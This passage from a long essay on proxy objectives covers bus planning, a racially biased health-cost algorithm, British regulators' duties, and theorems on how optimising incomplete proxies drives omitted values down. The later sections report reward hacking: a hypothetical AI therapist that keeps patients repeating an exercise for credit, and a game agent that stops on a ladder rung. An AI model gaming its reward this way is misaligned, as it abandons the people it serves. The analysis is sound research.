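where uᵢ is what person *i* gains and wᵢ is how much that gain counts. With equal weights the commuters' plan wins, by 1,000 minutes to 800. If a patient's minute counts for more than 1.25 commuter minutes, the patients' plan wins. Equal weights are simpler than unequal ones, but they still express a view about whose time matters.

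Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that such questions cannot be settled neutrally with a single number. Economists call a plan *Pareto optimal* if no alternative makes anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If the two bus plans are the only options, both are Pareto optimal, since switching from either to the other hurts somebody. Efficiency therefore gives no reason to prefer one, and Kloumann and Tygert point out that choosing between them is a question of fairness. In Chattanooga, the total-utility and max-min objectives reflected different answers to that question and produced different networks.

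Kloumann and Tygert also use a result from statistics. Suppose someone wants to estimate three unrelated averages, such as rainfall, dogs' weights and the length of phone calls, from equally noisy data on each. In 1961 James and Stein showed that adjusting each estimate using the data on the other two can give a lower expected total of squared errors than estimating each average from its own data alone, whatever the true averages are. This is possible because the errors are added together, so the method can lower the total while making one particular estimate worse. Likewise, the sum of people's gains can rise while one person's situation gets worse.

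Somebody also decides whose gains are counted. Laufer and colleagues imagine a company board deciding what to do with its earnings. A board without union members may pay dividends to keep investors happy, while one with union members may put more into wages. Both boards may leave out the people who live downstream of the company's factory, who may not even know that it pollutes their river.

Kloumann and Tygert accept that a single objective is good enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, but they think it fails for systems that deal with people, who differ too much for one number to represent them. This is a strong argument against calling any such number neutral. However, a council with one bus budget still has to choose a plan, which means somehow weighing the needs of patients against those of commuters.

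### Access as a constraint and as an objective

A value such as access or fairness can enter a formula as a constraint or as part of the objective. Laufer and colleagues show that the difference can matter a great deal. A constraint rules out some plans but gives no reason to prefer any of the remaining plans over the others. If a city requires a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats in a new tower, a developer seeking the highest profit will tend to build only that number.

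Suppose a council is considering bus routes to three outlying estates with 1,000 residents each. The routes would cost £1.5 million, £2 million and £4 million a year. The council could write its concern for access into the formula in several ways:

| How access enters the formula | Normal costs | Costs double |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint: spend as little as possible while serving at least 1,000 residents | 1,000 served for £1.5m | 1,000 served for £3m |
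| Part of the objective: count each resident served as worth £2,500, subtract the cost, and maximise the result | 2,000 served for £3.5m | nobody served |
| Sole objective: serve as many residents as possible within a budget of £3.5m | 2,000 served for £3.5m | 1,000 served for £3m |

At normal costs, the constraint leaves the second estate without a bus, although the council values that route at £2.5 million and it would cost only £2 million. The first formula counts the route only as an expense. When costs double, the first estate's bus costs £3 million, which is more than the £2.5 million at which the council values the service, so the estate loses its bus under the second formula but keeps it under the constraint. A formula that combines access with other things in a single total guarantees no minimum level of access, and if enough money is at stake, the plan it ranks best may provide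 none.

The second formula also depends heavily on the £2,500 figure. At £1,400 per resident, the council would run no routes even at normal costs, and above £4,000 it would run all three. Someone has to choose the figure, because information about buses can't determine it.

Laufer and colleagues compare two ways of running a city's transport that resemble the first and third rows. Private companies can maximise profit under contracts that require some service to poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency can maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements account for access and money, but they can lead to very different levels of access. But making access the sole objective does not protect every community. The third estate gets no bus under any of the formulas because its residents cost the most to reach.

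Some values make no sense as a sole objective. Carmakers advertise that they aim to build the safest cars, but Laufer and colleagues point out that a car is safest when it stays parked. In practice, many carmakers probably treat safety as a constraint on decisions about speed, comfort and profit.

The bare-minimum result holds only when going beyond the minimum would leave the decision-maker worse off. If the first two bus routes made a profit, a private company would run both, and the requirement to serve 1,000 people would change nothing. Kloumann and Tygert think more highly of constraints than Laufer and colleagues do. They argue that when people disagree or try to cheat, setting boundaries can be more robust than maximising, and that constraints usually affect the outcome more than any optimisation within them. The bus example supports both views, since the constraint protected the first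 estate when costs doubled but did nothing for the second estate when costs were normal.

### Cost as a proxy for medical need

In the 2010s many American health systems used software to choose patients for high-risk care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary-care appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year.

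The health systems wanted to give places to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, so they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would. Need is also hard to measure, so the software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. It did not use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those at or above the 55th.

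The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest that the reasons may include poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, an accurate forecast of costs underestimated Black patients' needs.

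The researchers then trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of the data, changing only what each one predicted, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
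| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those selected. The new group accounted for a smaller share of spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would have had a reason to keep the old target. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable target, since saving money was part of the programme's purpose, but they add that such programmes don't reduce costs across the board and work mainly by preventing medical crises.

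The paper also includes a much larger rise in the proportion of Black patients among those automatically identified, from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but none of the new algorithms came close to producing that rise.

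The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients after the researchers contacted it, and confirmed the result. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted costs cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The change was experimental, and in 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were still working to include the improvements in a future version.

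The case is now a standard example of *label bias*, which arises when an algorithm learns to predict something that differs systematically from what its users care about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) used it to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients such tools select. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the original findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's national data largely resolve that concern for this product but don't show how large the bias was in other products. The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since a patient with several well-controlled illnesses may gain little from an extra nurse.

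### The legal duties of British regulators

Unlike the hospital software, which had one target, British regulators have several aims, and the law puts some of them ahead of others. From 1984 the British government sold its telephone, gas, water and electricity monopolies, and needed a way to control companies whose customers could not easily leave. The economist Stephen Littlechild proposed a formula called RPI−X, which let prices rise by the rate of inflation minus an efficiency factor X. If inflation was 4% and X was 1%, prices could rise by 3%. Leek notes that Littlechild meant the formula to "hold the fort" until competition arrived, which in many services it never really did.

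A company under such a formula can maximise profit with the price cap as a constraint. The state of a river affects this calculation only if another rule or charge makes it. Much therefore depends on what the regulator must consider, which British law sets out as "general duties". Leek read the original laws of 1984–1993 and the versions in force in 2026, and sorted each duty by subject and rank. She put prices, competition, efficiency and company finances under "the deal", and the environment, safety and vulnerable customers under "society".

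In the original laws, 2 of the 18 primary duties concerned society, compared with 9 of the 10 duties that only required a regulator to "have regard to" something. Later amendments raised the number of primary duties concerning society to 6 of 21. Leek finds that this happened mostly because governments added new duties and left the old ones in place. She calls this the "patch loop", in which the government fixes the visible problem with a cap, a target or an exception, keeps the underlying objective, and does the same when another gap appears.

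Her main example is Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, and the legislation supports much of what she writes about it. According to Ofwat's *Our duties*, it must act in the way it thinks will best protect consumers and ensure that companies carry out their statutory functions and can finance them, in particular through reasonable returns on capital. The 2003 text of the *Water Industry Act 1991* also confirms the ranking, since it makes a further set of duties "subject to" the first. Parliament has kept adding duties, including one to contribute to sustainable development and, by the July 2015 version of the Act, one to further a "resilience objective".

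Leek also observes that the words "river", "pollution" and "sewage" do not appear in Ofwat's general duties, but the law covers these matters more than that suggests. According to UNEP's summary of the *Water Industry Act 1991*, the general duties are in section 2, and sections 3 and 4 contain separate duties on environmental protection. Ofwat says the duties in sections 2 and 3 govern most of its work. The general duties also require Ofwat to see that sewerage companies do their job properly, which includes dealing with sewage.

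The counts depend on how Leek sorts the duties into her two categories. She puts protecting consumers from high prices under "the deal", although low bills matter most to poor households, and she acknowledges that cheap bills and financially healthy companies benefit everyone. Counting also gives a sweeping duty the same weight as a minor one. The counts show which concerns Parliament put first, but not whether Ofwat would have decided differently with a different list of duties.

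Leek describes the general duties as remarkably close to an objective function, but they lack weights. Section 2 of the Act requires Ofwat to act in the manner it "considers is best calculated" to achieve several things at once. The Act ranks the duties, but it leaves Ofwat to judge how to trade one primary duty off against another. For example, if higher bills would make a company's finances safer, Ofwat has to decide how much more customers should pay for that safety.

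The law also splits one decision between two regulators, much as the transport authority split its decision on lanes and tolls. Ofwat controls what water companies may charge, while the Environment Agency polices pollution in England. Customers' bills largely pay for better sewers, so it is hard to decide how clean a river should be without also deciding how much customers should pay.

### Who chose the objective

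In her Aeon essay *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation* (October 2026), the philosopher Sasha Mudd objects to leaving the choice of ends outside the calculation. According to Neely's summary in *Boards ask how a model performs* (2026), she traces much of the AI field to David Hume's view that reason only finds the means to ends it did not set. Developers accordingly judge an AI system by how well it pursues someone else's goal. Immanuel Kant thought that people could also use reason to judge whether an end was worth pursuing.

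Mudd argues that this question remains even when people define intelligence as optimisation. Whoever controls the objective answers it, often without anyone noticing, and ends such as profit, speed and engagement become defaults that nobody has openly debated. In her words, "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture". She also worries that people who get used to systems predicting and ranking them will lose confidence in their ability to ask which ends deserve their allegiance. In a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) praises her account of the two philosophers but disagrees with her conclusion. He adds that she should have discussed Hume's moral sense, which makes Hume's view of where ends come from more substantial than it sounds.

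One reply is that people can at least inspect and dispute a written formula. A councillor who chooses the hospital patients' bus plan on instinct still treats a patient's minute as worth at least 1.25 commuter minutes, but nobody else can see that figure. If it were written into a formula, commuters could argue that it was too high.

The hospital case gives this reply some support. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its source because, unusually, they had access to the software's inputs, outputs and objective. The doctors' discretion did little to correct it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these figures don't isolate the doctors' judgement, but human involvement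 clearly raised the share of Black patients much less than changing the target could have.

But a formula does not reveal everything about the choice behind it. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth by switching to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The calculation is the same whether the company's analysts knew about the conditions or never asked. An official can also make almost any decision look optimal after the fact by restricting the options and choosing an objective that favours it. For these reasons, Laufer and colleagues want organisations to document how they use optimisation. Neely suggests executives should know, for every important AI system, what it is optimising, who decided that, what they gave up in exchange and when they will review the choice.

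Even a well-known objective can go unchallenged for years. Specialists knew that health-care algorithms were built to predict costs, and when the Society of Actuaries reviewed ten of the most widely used in 2016, it judged them by how accurately they predicted costs. By that standard the software worked well for both Black and white patients. Its bias showed up only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with blood tests, diagnoses and other records of how ill patients were.

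## Why values left out of the metric are driven down

The hospital software counted patients' illnesses only where they led to costs. But leaving a value out of a formula does not by itself reduce it, and the value could stay the same or even rise along with the proxy. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe conditions under which an omitted value must fall as far as it can. They had in mind a designer who gives a robot an incomplete goal, but the mathematics applies equally well to a school board or a bus agency.

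### The model and its main theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by a list of features, each a number that people want to be higher. In a school, the features might be reading, arithmetic, science, art and fitness. Each feature has a lower bound, such as no art lessons at all. A cost function C gives every state s of the world a cost, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Raising one feature while the others stay fixed raises the cost. True utility U(s) depends on every feature, the proxy depends on only some of them, and each increases with every feature it depends on.

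An optimiser then changes the state step by step to raise the proxy as high as possible. By the theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a school has reached the highest test score it can while still teaching a little art. If the head moves some teaching time from art to reading, the score goes up, because the test covers reading but not art. The earlier score was therefore not the highest possible, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to any omitted feature that is still above its minimum.

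This proof does not use true utility. Even if the townspeople love art more than anything else the school does, the school ends up in the same state.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Cutting art must free resources that can go to reading, however little art is left. If children who draw also learn to read faster, cutting art may lower the reading score. A higher proxy score must also always count as better. If a board asks only that every child pass, the head has no reason to keep cutting art once they all do. Finally, the optimiser must be able to move resources between features in small amounts, and must continue until no further improvement is possible.

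Real systems only partly meet these assumptions. The ridership concept for Des Moines would have reduced coverage, but not close to zero, because a bus on a busy street carries passengers and also gives everyone living there a stop. An agency cannot remove that coverage without losing riders. The theorem applies to the lightly used routes on the outskirts, which add coverage but few riders.

The lower bound is often set by a written rule. A developer required to include a certain number of rent-stabilised flats, for example, tends to build exactly that number. More generally, the theorem shows that whatever the proxy omits ends up at the minimum set by law, physics or other people.

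Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four features, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If none can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 of each, which totals 20. A site optimised only for revenue and engagement quality will end with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, which totals about 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two features the proxy included.

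### An example with two values

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, reduces the problem to two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

In a simple model, true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Each additional unit of either uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when the budget is split equally and x and y are both about 3.32. Because beauty is hard to measure, the proxy is x alone.

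Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 budget units. The table shows an optimiser that uses the remaining 4 units first and then starts to cut beauty.

| Happiness and beauty | Budget used | True value | Beauty given up per extra unit of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 6 | none yet |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 19 |

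At first the proxy works well, since there is money to spare and happiness can rise without any loss of beauty. Once the budget runs out, each further gain in happiness means giving up more beauty than the last. The final quarter-unit of happiness takes away two units of beauty, and the optimiser still makes the trade because it raises the proxy.

Suppose instead that the world starts at (2, 2), which uses only 8 units of budget. Happiness can double to 4 before beauty has to fall, raising true value from 4 to 6. The optimiser then continues to the same end point as before, (4.25, 0), where true value has fallen to 4.25 but is still above its starting level. Optimising the same proxy equally hard leaves the first society worse off and the second slightly better off.

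The theorem establishes only where the optimiser ends up. A less efficient optimiser could cut beauty before using up the spare budget, and true value might then fall from the first step.

### Why imperfect measurement is not enough

True value does not fall merely because a measure is inaccurate. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on an online forum, considers a proxy that equals the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size. The post reports that pushing such a proxy as high as possible is still best, since the highest scores tend to occur where the noise and the goal are both high.

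The assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal fails when values share a budget. In Neth's example, the measure is happiness (x) and the goal is happiness plus beauty (x + y), so the error is x − (x + y), or −y. It depends entirely on beauty, one of the two things people value. Once the budget is spent, happiness can rise only if beauty falls, which moves the error from −3 towards 0.

Noise can also do harm if it is sometimes enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that the effect of over-optimising depends on how often the discrepancy between the measure and the goal takes extreme values, which is described by the tail of its distribution. When the tail is long, pushing the measure up can reduce the goal rather than merely fail to raise it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends this work to cases where the goal and the discrepancy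 are not independent, as is usually the case when they draw on the same budget.

In a 2022 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein used the name "the strong version of Goodhart's law" for cases where optimising a metric harms the goal it was meant to serve. He warned that the goal may end up much worse off than if people had done nothing. He took the idea from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. He suggested that the same happens in schools, science and politics, but offered these cases as untested analogies.

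The strong version is false as a universal law, since the society that started at (2, 2) finished ahead. Overfitting doesn't always grow with a model's power either. Sohl-Dickstein fitted models of different sizes to the same ten data points. The model with 10 adjustable numbers matched the points only by varying wildly elsewhere, while the model with 10,000 matched them and stayed smooth in between.

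### When losing the omitted values makes things worse

Driving every omitted feature to its minimum can be harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives an example in which the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. If neither feature can go below zero, optimising the proxy puts the whole budget into y and leaves x at zero. This also maximises true value, because a unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x and is worth twice as much.

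The theorem therefore needs a further condition before it counts against proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add one that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that the cost function allows and that reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that the cost function rules out or that is worse than the chosen level. This typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each extra unit of a feature adds less and less value relative to how much it raises the cost function.

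The paper's second theorem shows that compactness is necessary and sufficient for true utility to be driven arbitrarily low in the following sense. However low a level of utility we choose, optimising any proxy that omits a feature will push true utility to that level or below if the lower bound on an omitted feature is low enough.

Neth's example meets the condition, and changing the lower bound on beauty shows how the theorem works. If beauty can fall as low as −10, so that the world can become actively ugly, the optimiser will reduce it all the way to −10 to gain about 0.07 more happiness, and true value will end at about −5.7. With a lower bound of −100, true value would end near −96.

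Neth considers Compactness too weak because it does not guarantee any harm under the bounds that actually apply. The condition holds in his original example, yet the society that started at (2, 2) ended up better off because beauty could not fall below zero. Many real values have a similar floor; for example, the amount of art a school teaches cannot fall below zero.

Neth also considers Compactness too strong because it rules out every utility function that has a minimum. If true utility can never drop below zero, every affordable state has a utility of at least zero. The set of these states is unbounded, since the condition ignores the features' lower bounds and cutting a feature never makes a state unaffordable. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps true utility between 0 and 1 and leaves the ranking of states unchanged. An optimiser starting at (3, 3) still leaves people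 worse off by their own ranking, but Compactness now fails. Compactness therefore cannot explain the loss, because whether it holds depends on how utility is scaled.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state where true utility is at its highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today.

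Minimal Balance ensures that the state with the highest proxy is not the best one. Neth defends it by imagining the features as parties bargaining over a budget. The best settlement for everyone would be unlikely to give nothing to the parties absent from the bargaining. Actual Balance is the stronger claim that maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now.

In the two-value example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has a beauty of 3.32. The best possible state with no beauty has a true value of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the society that starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, but fails for the one that starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4.

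Both conditions also assume less about utility than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking, which may be incomplete. People who doubt that a school's value can be expressed as a number can still accept both conditions.

The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion. The theorem puts the omitted feature at its minimum, and the condition is that this outcome is worse than today. But townspeople can still judge whether the condition holds by asking whether even the best imaginable school with no art, however well its pupils read, would be worse than the school they have. If they think it would, they have a reason to expect that raising the score without limit will eventually harm the school. If they would happily accept a school without art, they need a different objection.

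### Where real systems start

Neth thinks Actual Balance is often true because the world is already "at least somewhat well-rounded". *Constructing Goodhart* gives a more specific reason, using the old story in which managers judged Soviet factories by the number of nails they made, and the factories turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

The value of a nail factory's output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. The number of nails is a good guide when the manager is deciding how many machines to run, since extra machines don't affect size or strength. It can be a bad guide when he chooses the mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails but also smaller ones. Even then, choosing the mould that makes more nails could improve the output if the current one makes nails that are far too big.

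The post argues that a factory can seldom improve one indicator without harming another, because people usually agree to such changes at once and somebody will already have made them. The remaining changes set one department against another. The factory is then near a Pareto optimum, where raising the number of nails must make something else worse. A factory with a culture of needless perfectionism might still benefit from a push for quantity, but only up to a point.

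Public systems may be further from that position than a factory is. The bus redesign in Des Moines, for example, improved both coverage and access to jobs despite a cut in service. An agency with that much room for improvement resembles the society at (2, 2), and pushing hard on one target may help it for some time.

### How much is lost

Neth defines two measures of the damage. Let s⁰ be the starting state and s* the state in which the proxy is highest.

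- **Ideal proxy loss** is the highest attainable true utility minus U(s*).
- **Actual proxy loss** is U(s⁰) − U(s*).

The ideal loss in the example is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40, regardless of the starting point. The actual loss is about 1.75 from (3, 3), but starting from (2, 2) produces a gain of about 0.25. A critic who compares the result with the best possible plan can therefore correctly find a loss while a defender who compares it with the past correctly finds a gain.

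The ideal loss also shows how much value is worth giving up to avoid the proxy. Suppose a government could find out what people truly value and maximise that instead, but the research and administration would use up 2 units of value. It should do so, because 6.64 − 2 = 4.64 is more than 4.25. If the work used up 3 units, the government would do better to maximise the proxy, even though doing so destroys all the beauty.

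Most of the ideal loss in this example comes from optimising the proxy too far. At (3.58, 3), when the optimiser has used the spare budget but not yet cut any beauty, true value is only 0.06 below the best attainable. Neth discusses stopping early and changing the proxy as remedies. Both require a way to tell when true value has begun to fall, but people use a proxy because true value is hard to observe.

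### How accurate a proxy would have to be

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how small a proxy's errors would have to be to rule out disaster. It calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives true value to its lowest possible level.

One of their examples is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Letting both trains go straight has a true value of 0.9. Diverting one is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train it is, and diverting both causes a crash, worth 0. Suppose a proxy gives the first three outcomes their correct values but gives the crash a value of 1. An optimiser that follows this proxy will crash the trains, even though the proxy is correct for three of the four outcomes.

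The general result for a finite number of states has the same form. If people regard no state as perfect, allowing an error in even one state makes a catastrophic proxy possible. If people regard several states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to undervalue all of them as well as overvalue a terrible one, so designers can tolerate more errors.

Cross and colleagues also study worlds that vary continuously. Designers test the proxy on randomly chosen states and accept it if it rarely differs from true value by more than a small tolerance. However strict the test, some catastrophic proxy can pass it. The researchers construct one essentially by adding a very thin spike to the true values at the worst state. The thinner the spike, the less likely a test is to land on it, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will find it.

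Cross and colleagues are careful to say that their result only shows what is possible. They describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely each proxy is to emerge from the process that produces it. A school board therefore has little reason to worry about a spike in its test, since nobody would write a formula that gave top marks to precisely the worst school. The swap argument is more relevant because it applies to every proxy that leaves something out.

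Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include everything of value but weight it wrongly. In their example, a restaurant manager counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. If the weights are wrong, the highest-scoring plan may be to serve as many cheap meals as possible to customers who hate them. In general, optimising such a proxy can push true value as low as the worst point on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no valued thing can be increased without reducing another.

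In Neth's example, the worst points on the frontier are (4.25, 0) and its mirror image. A proxy that counts both features can therefore do as much damage as one that ignores beauty, but only if it gives happiness at least 19 times the weight of beauty. If it gives happiness 3 times the weight, the optimiser stops at about (3.91, 2.32), where true value is 6.23. The ideal loss is then about 0.42 instead of 2.40, so giving beauty a third of its proper weight prevents more than four-fifths of the damage.

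With rough weights, that protection depends on each extra unit of a good thing using up much more of the budget than the last. Suppose instead that every unit uses the same amount, so the budget is x + y ≤ 5. If true value is 2x + y and the proxy reverses the weights to x + 2y, the optimiser puts the whole budget into y. That gives a true value of 5, when putting it all into x would have given 10.

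### Counting a step towards the goal

A formula can also fail because it rewards something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In one common treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. If the therapist earns credit for each short success, it may earn the most by repeating the one-minute exercise for ever, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more credit.

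The mathematical version has three stages. Waiting brings a reward of 0, the intermediate step brings a reward of −1, and reaching the goal brings a large reward M, after which the process returns to waiting. At each moment, the chance of moving from waiting to the intermediate step is small. The optimiser can stay at the intermediate step for any length of time.

Suppose M, the reward for reaching the goal, is 100 and the chance of moving on from waiting is 1% at each moment. A full cycle takes 102 moments on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per moment. Now let the proxy credit the intermediate step with 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward, instead of −1. Under this proxy, full cycles earn about 1.03 per moment, while staying at the intermediate step earns 5. The optimiser therefore stays there, and the true reward is −1 at every moment, the worst possible average.

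Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-stage example even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They model this confusion as a weighted mixture of a state's immediate reward and the future reward it makes possible. The mixture is dangerous here because the optimiser cannot reach the goal often and can easily remain at a stage that is promising but worthless in itself.

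They have no general theorem for more realistic settings, but they give an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that had learned its rewards from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

This mechanism differs from the swap because it can operate even when the proxy leaves nothing out and no resources move between values. It suggests a danger in broadening a narrow measure, which is the usual remedy. If a job centre that counts people placed in work also started counting interviews attended, it might gain a reason to keep its clients attending interviews.

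### Speed, uncertainty and correlation

None of these theorems predicts when the harm will occur. Neth notes that the swap argument applies only to the end of the process, and that saying anything about the pace would require further assumptions about how the system gets there. The omitted values might collapse within a year or hold up for a century. Public targets also rarely stay the same long enough for a system to reach its optimum, because ministers, budgets and laws change first.

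Limited optimisation may even be beneficial. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an optimiser that maximises a fixed proxy but is penalised for departing from a default way of acting. Without the penalty, a sufficiently capable optimiser causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. With the right penalty, even a proxy containing very little information can produce better results than the default. This result, called Goldilocks' Law, shows that a suitable proxy and degree of pressure exist, but a government would still have to find them.

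The catastrophe result depends on the restrictive assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. People usually generalise much further. For example, someone who has seen one town lose its last bus has a fair idea of what the same loss would mean for another town.

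The swap model also assumes that the optimiser knows exactly what its actions will do. Neth shows that the theorem still holds under uncertainty if each feature is treated as an average over the possible outcomes. But averages don't show which outcomes occur together. Suppose one reform might make a school excellent at everything or terrible at everything, while another is certain to make it excellent at either reading or art and terrible at the other. The two reforms can have the same averages, but many parents would not regard them as equally good.

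Proxies often measure something people do not value in itself but that tends to accompany what they do value. Neth shows that the theorem covers this case too. Suppose people care only about x and the proxy is y. If x uses resources that could raise y, the optimiser will drive x to its minimum, and the correlation that made y look like a good proxy will disappear.

The result is different when whatever raises the proxy also produces the omitted value. A person who tries to raise her daily step count by walking more will probably get fitter, and she cannot trade that fitness for more steps. In the model, the optimiser sets the level of each feature separately, subject only to the budget, but in practice people choose actions, such as a walk or a bus route, that change several features at once. An omitted value falls further when it is easier to find an action that raises the proxy without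 producing that value.

The model includes only one decision-maker and leaves out how other people react. A head teacher, however, has to raise the score through teachers and pupils who know that it matters, and some of them may find ways to raise it that she never considered. The woman counting her steps could also raise her count without walking, for example by attaching the counter to her dog.

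## How people respond when they are judged by a metric

If someone straps their step counter to a dog to raise the count, the count no longer tracks their fitness. Measures can also fail when nobody is trying to game them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy weakens its link with the goal, and only one requires other people with aims of their own.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from error in the measure, so every inexact measure has this mild defect. Height and basketball skill are correlated, but Manheim points out that the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few. If schools' scores are the sum of quality and luck, and both follow bell curves of equal width, a school that scores 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points above average in quality.

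*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a measure beyond the range covered by the data. Suppose a ministry finds that pupils with an hour of homework a night learn more than pupils with none, and orders schools to set five hours. No pupil in the data did five hours, and exhausted children may learn less. The relationship between homework and learning may be a curve that looks straight over the first hour, or a new factor, such as lost sleep, may outweigh the benefit past a certain point.

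In *causal* Goodhart, the official changes the measure, or something linked to it, without changing what produces the desired outcome. For example, pupils who sit at the front of a class tend to get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest pupils to the front, this pattern will probably vanish, because the seats did not cause the better grades.

*Adversarial* Goodhart happens when other people respond to the metric. If the same teacher announced that where pupils sat would count towards their grade, they would compete for the front row and the grades would be a worse measure of learning. The usual example is a story from colonial India, perhaps only a legend, in which people bred cobras to kill because the British paid for dead ones. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a better documented case. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina,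 gave her geography pupils answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating.

The four often occur together, so a ministry that sees test scores lose their value as a guide cannot conclude that teachers are cheating. Even an adversarial response need not involve cheating, because a teacher can follow every rule and still spend more of the week on what the test covers.

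### A teacher with two tasks

In the standard economic account of incentive pay, a worker does one task for an employer. Paying for results increases effort, and the main drawback is that the worker's income then depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this account could not explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage. In their model, the worker has several tasks, so pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them.

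Supporters of paying teachers according to pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and practice in speaking and writing, none of which the tests covered.

Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours on tested skills and t₂ hours on untested ones. The school observes only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ². It pays her a salary β plus a bonus α for each unit of x. To her, the arrangement is worth

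αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²,

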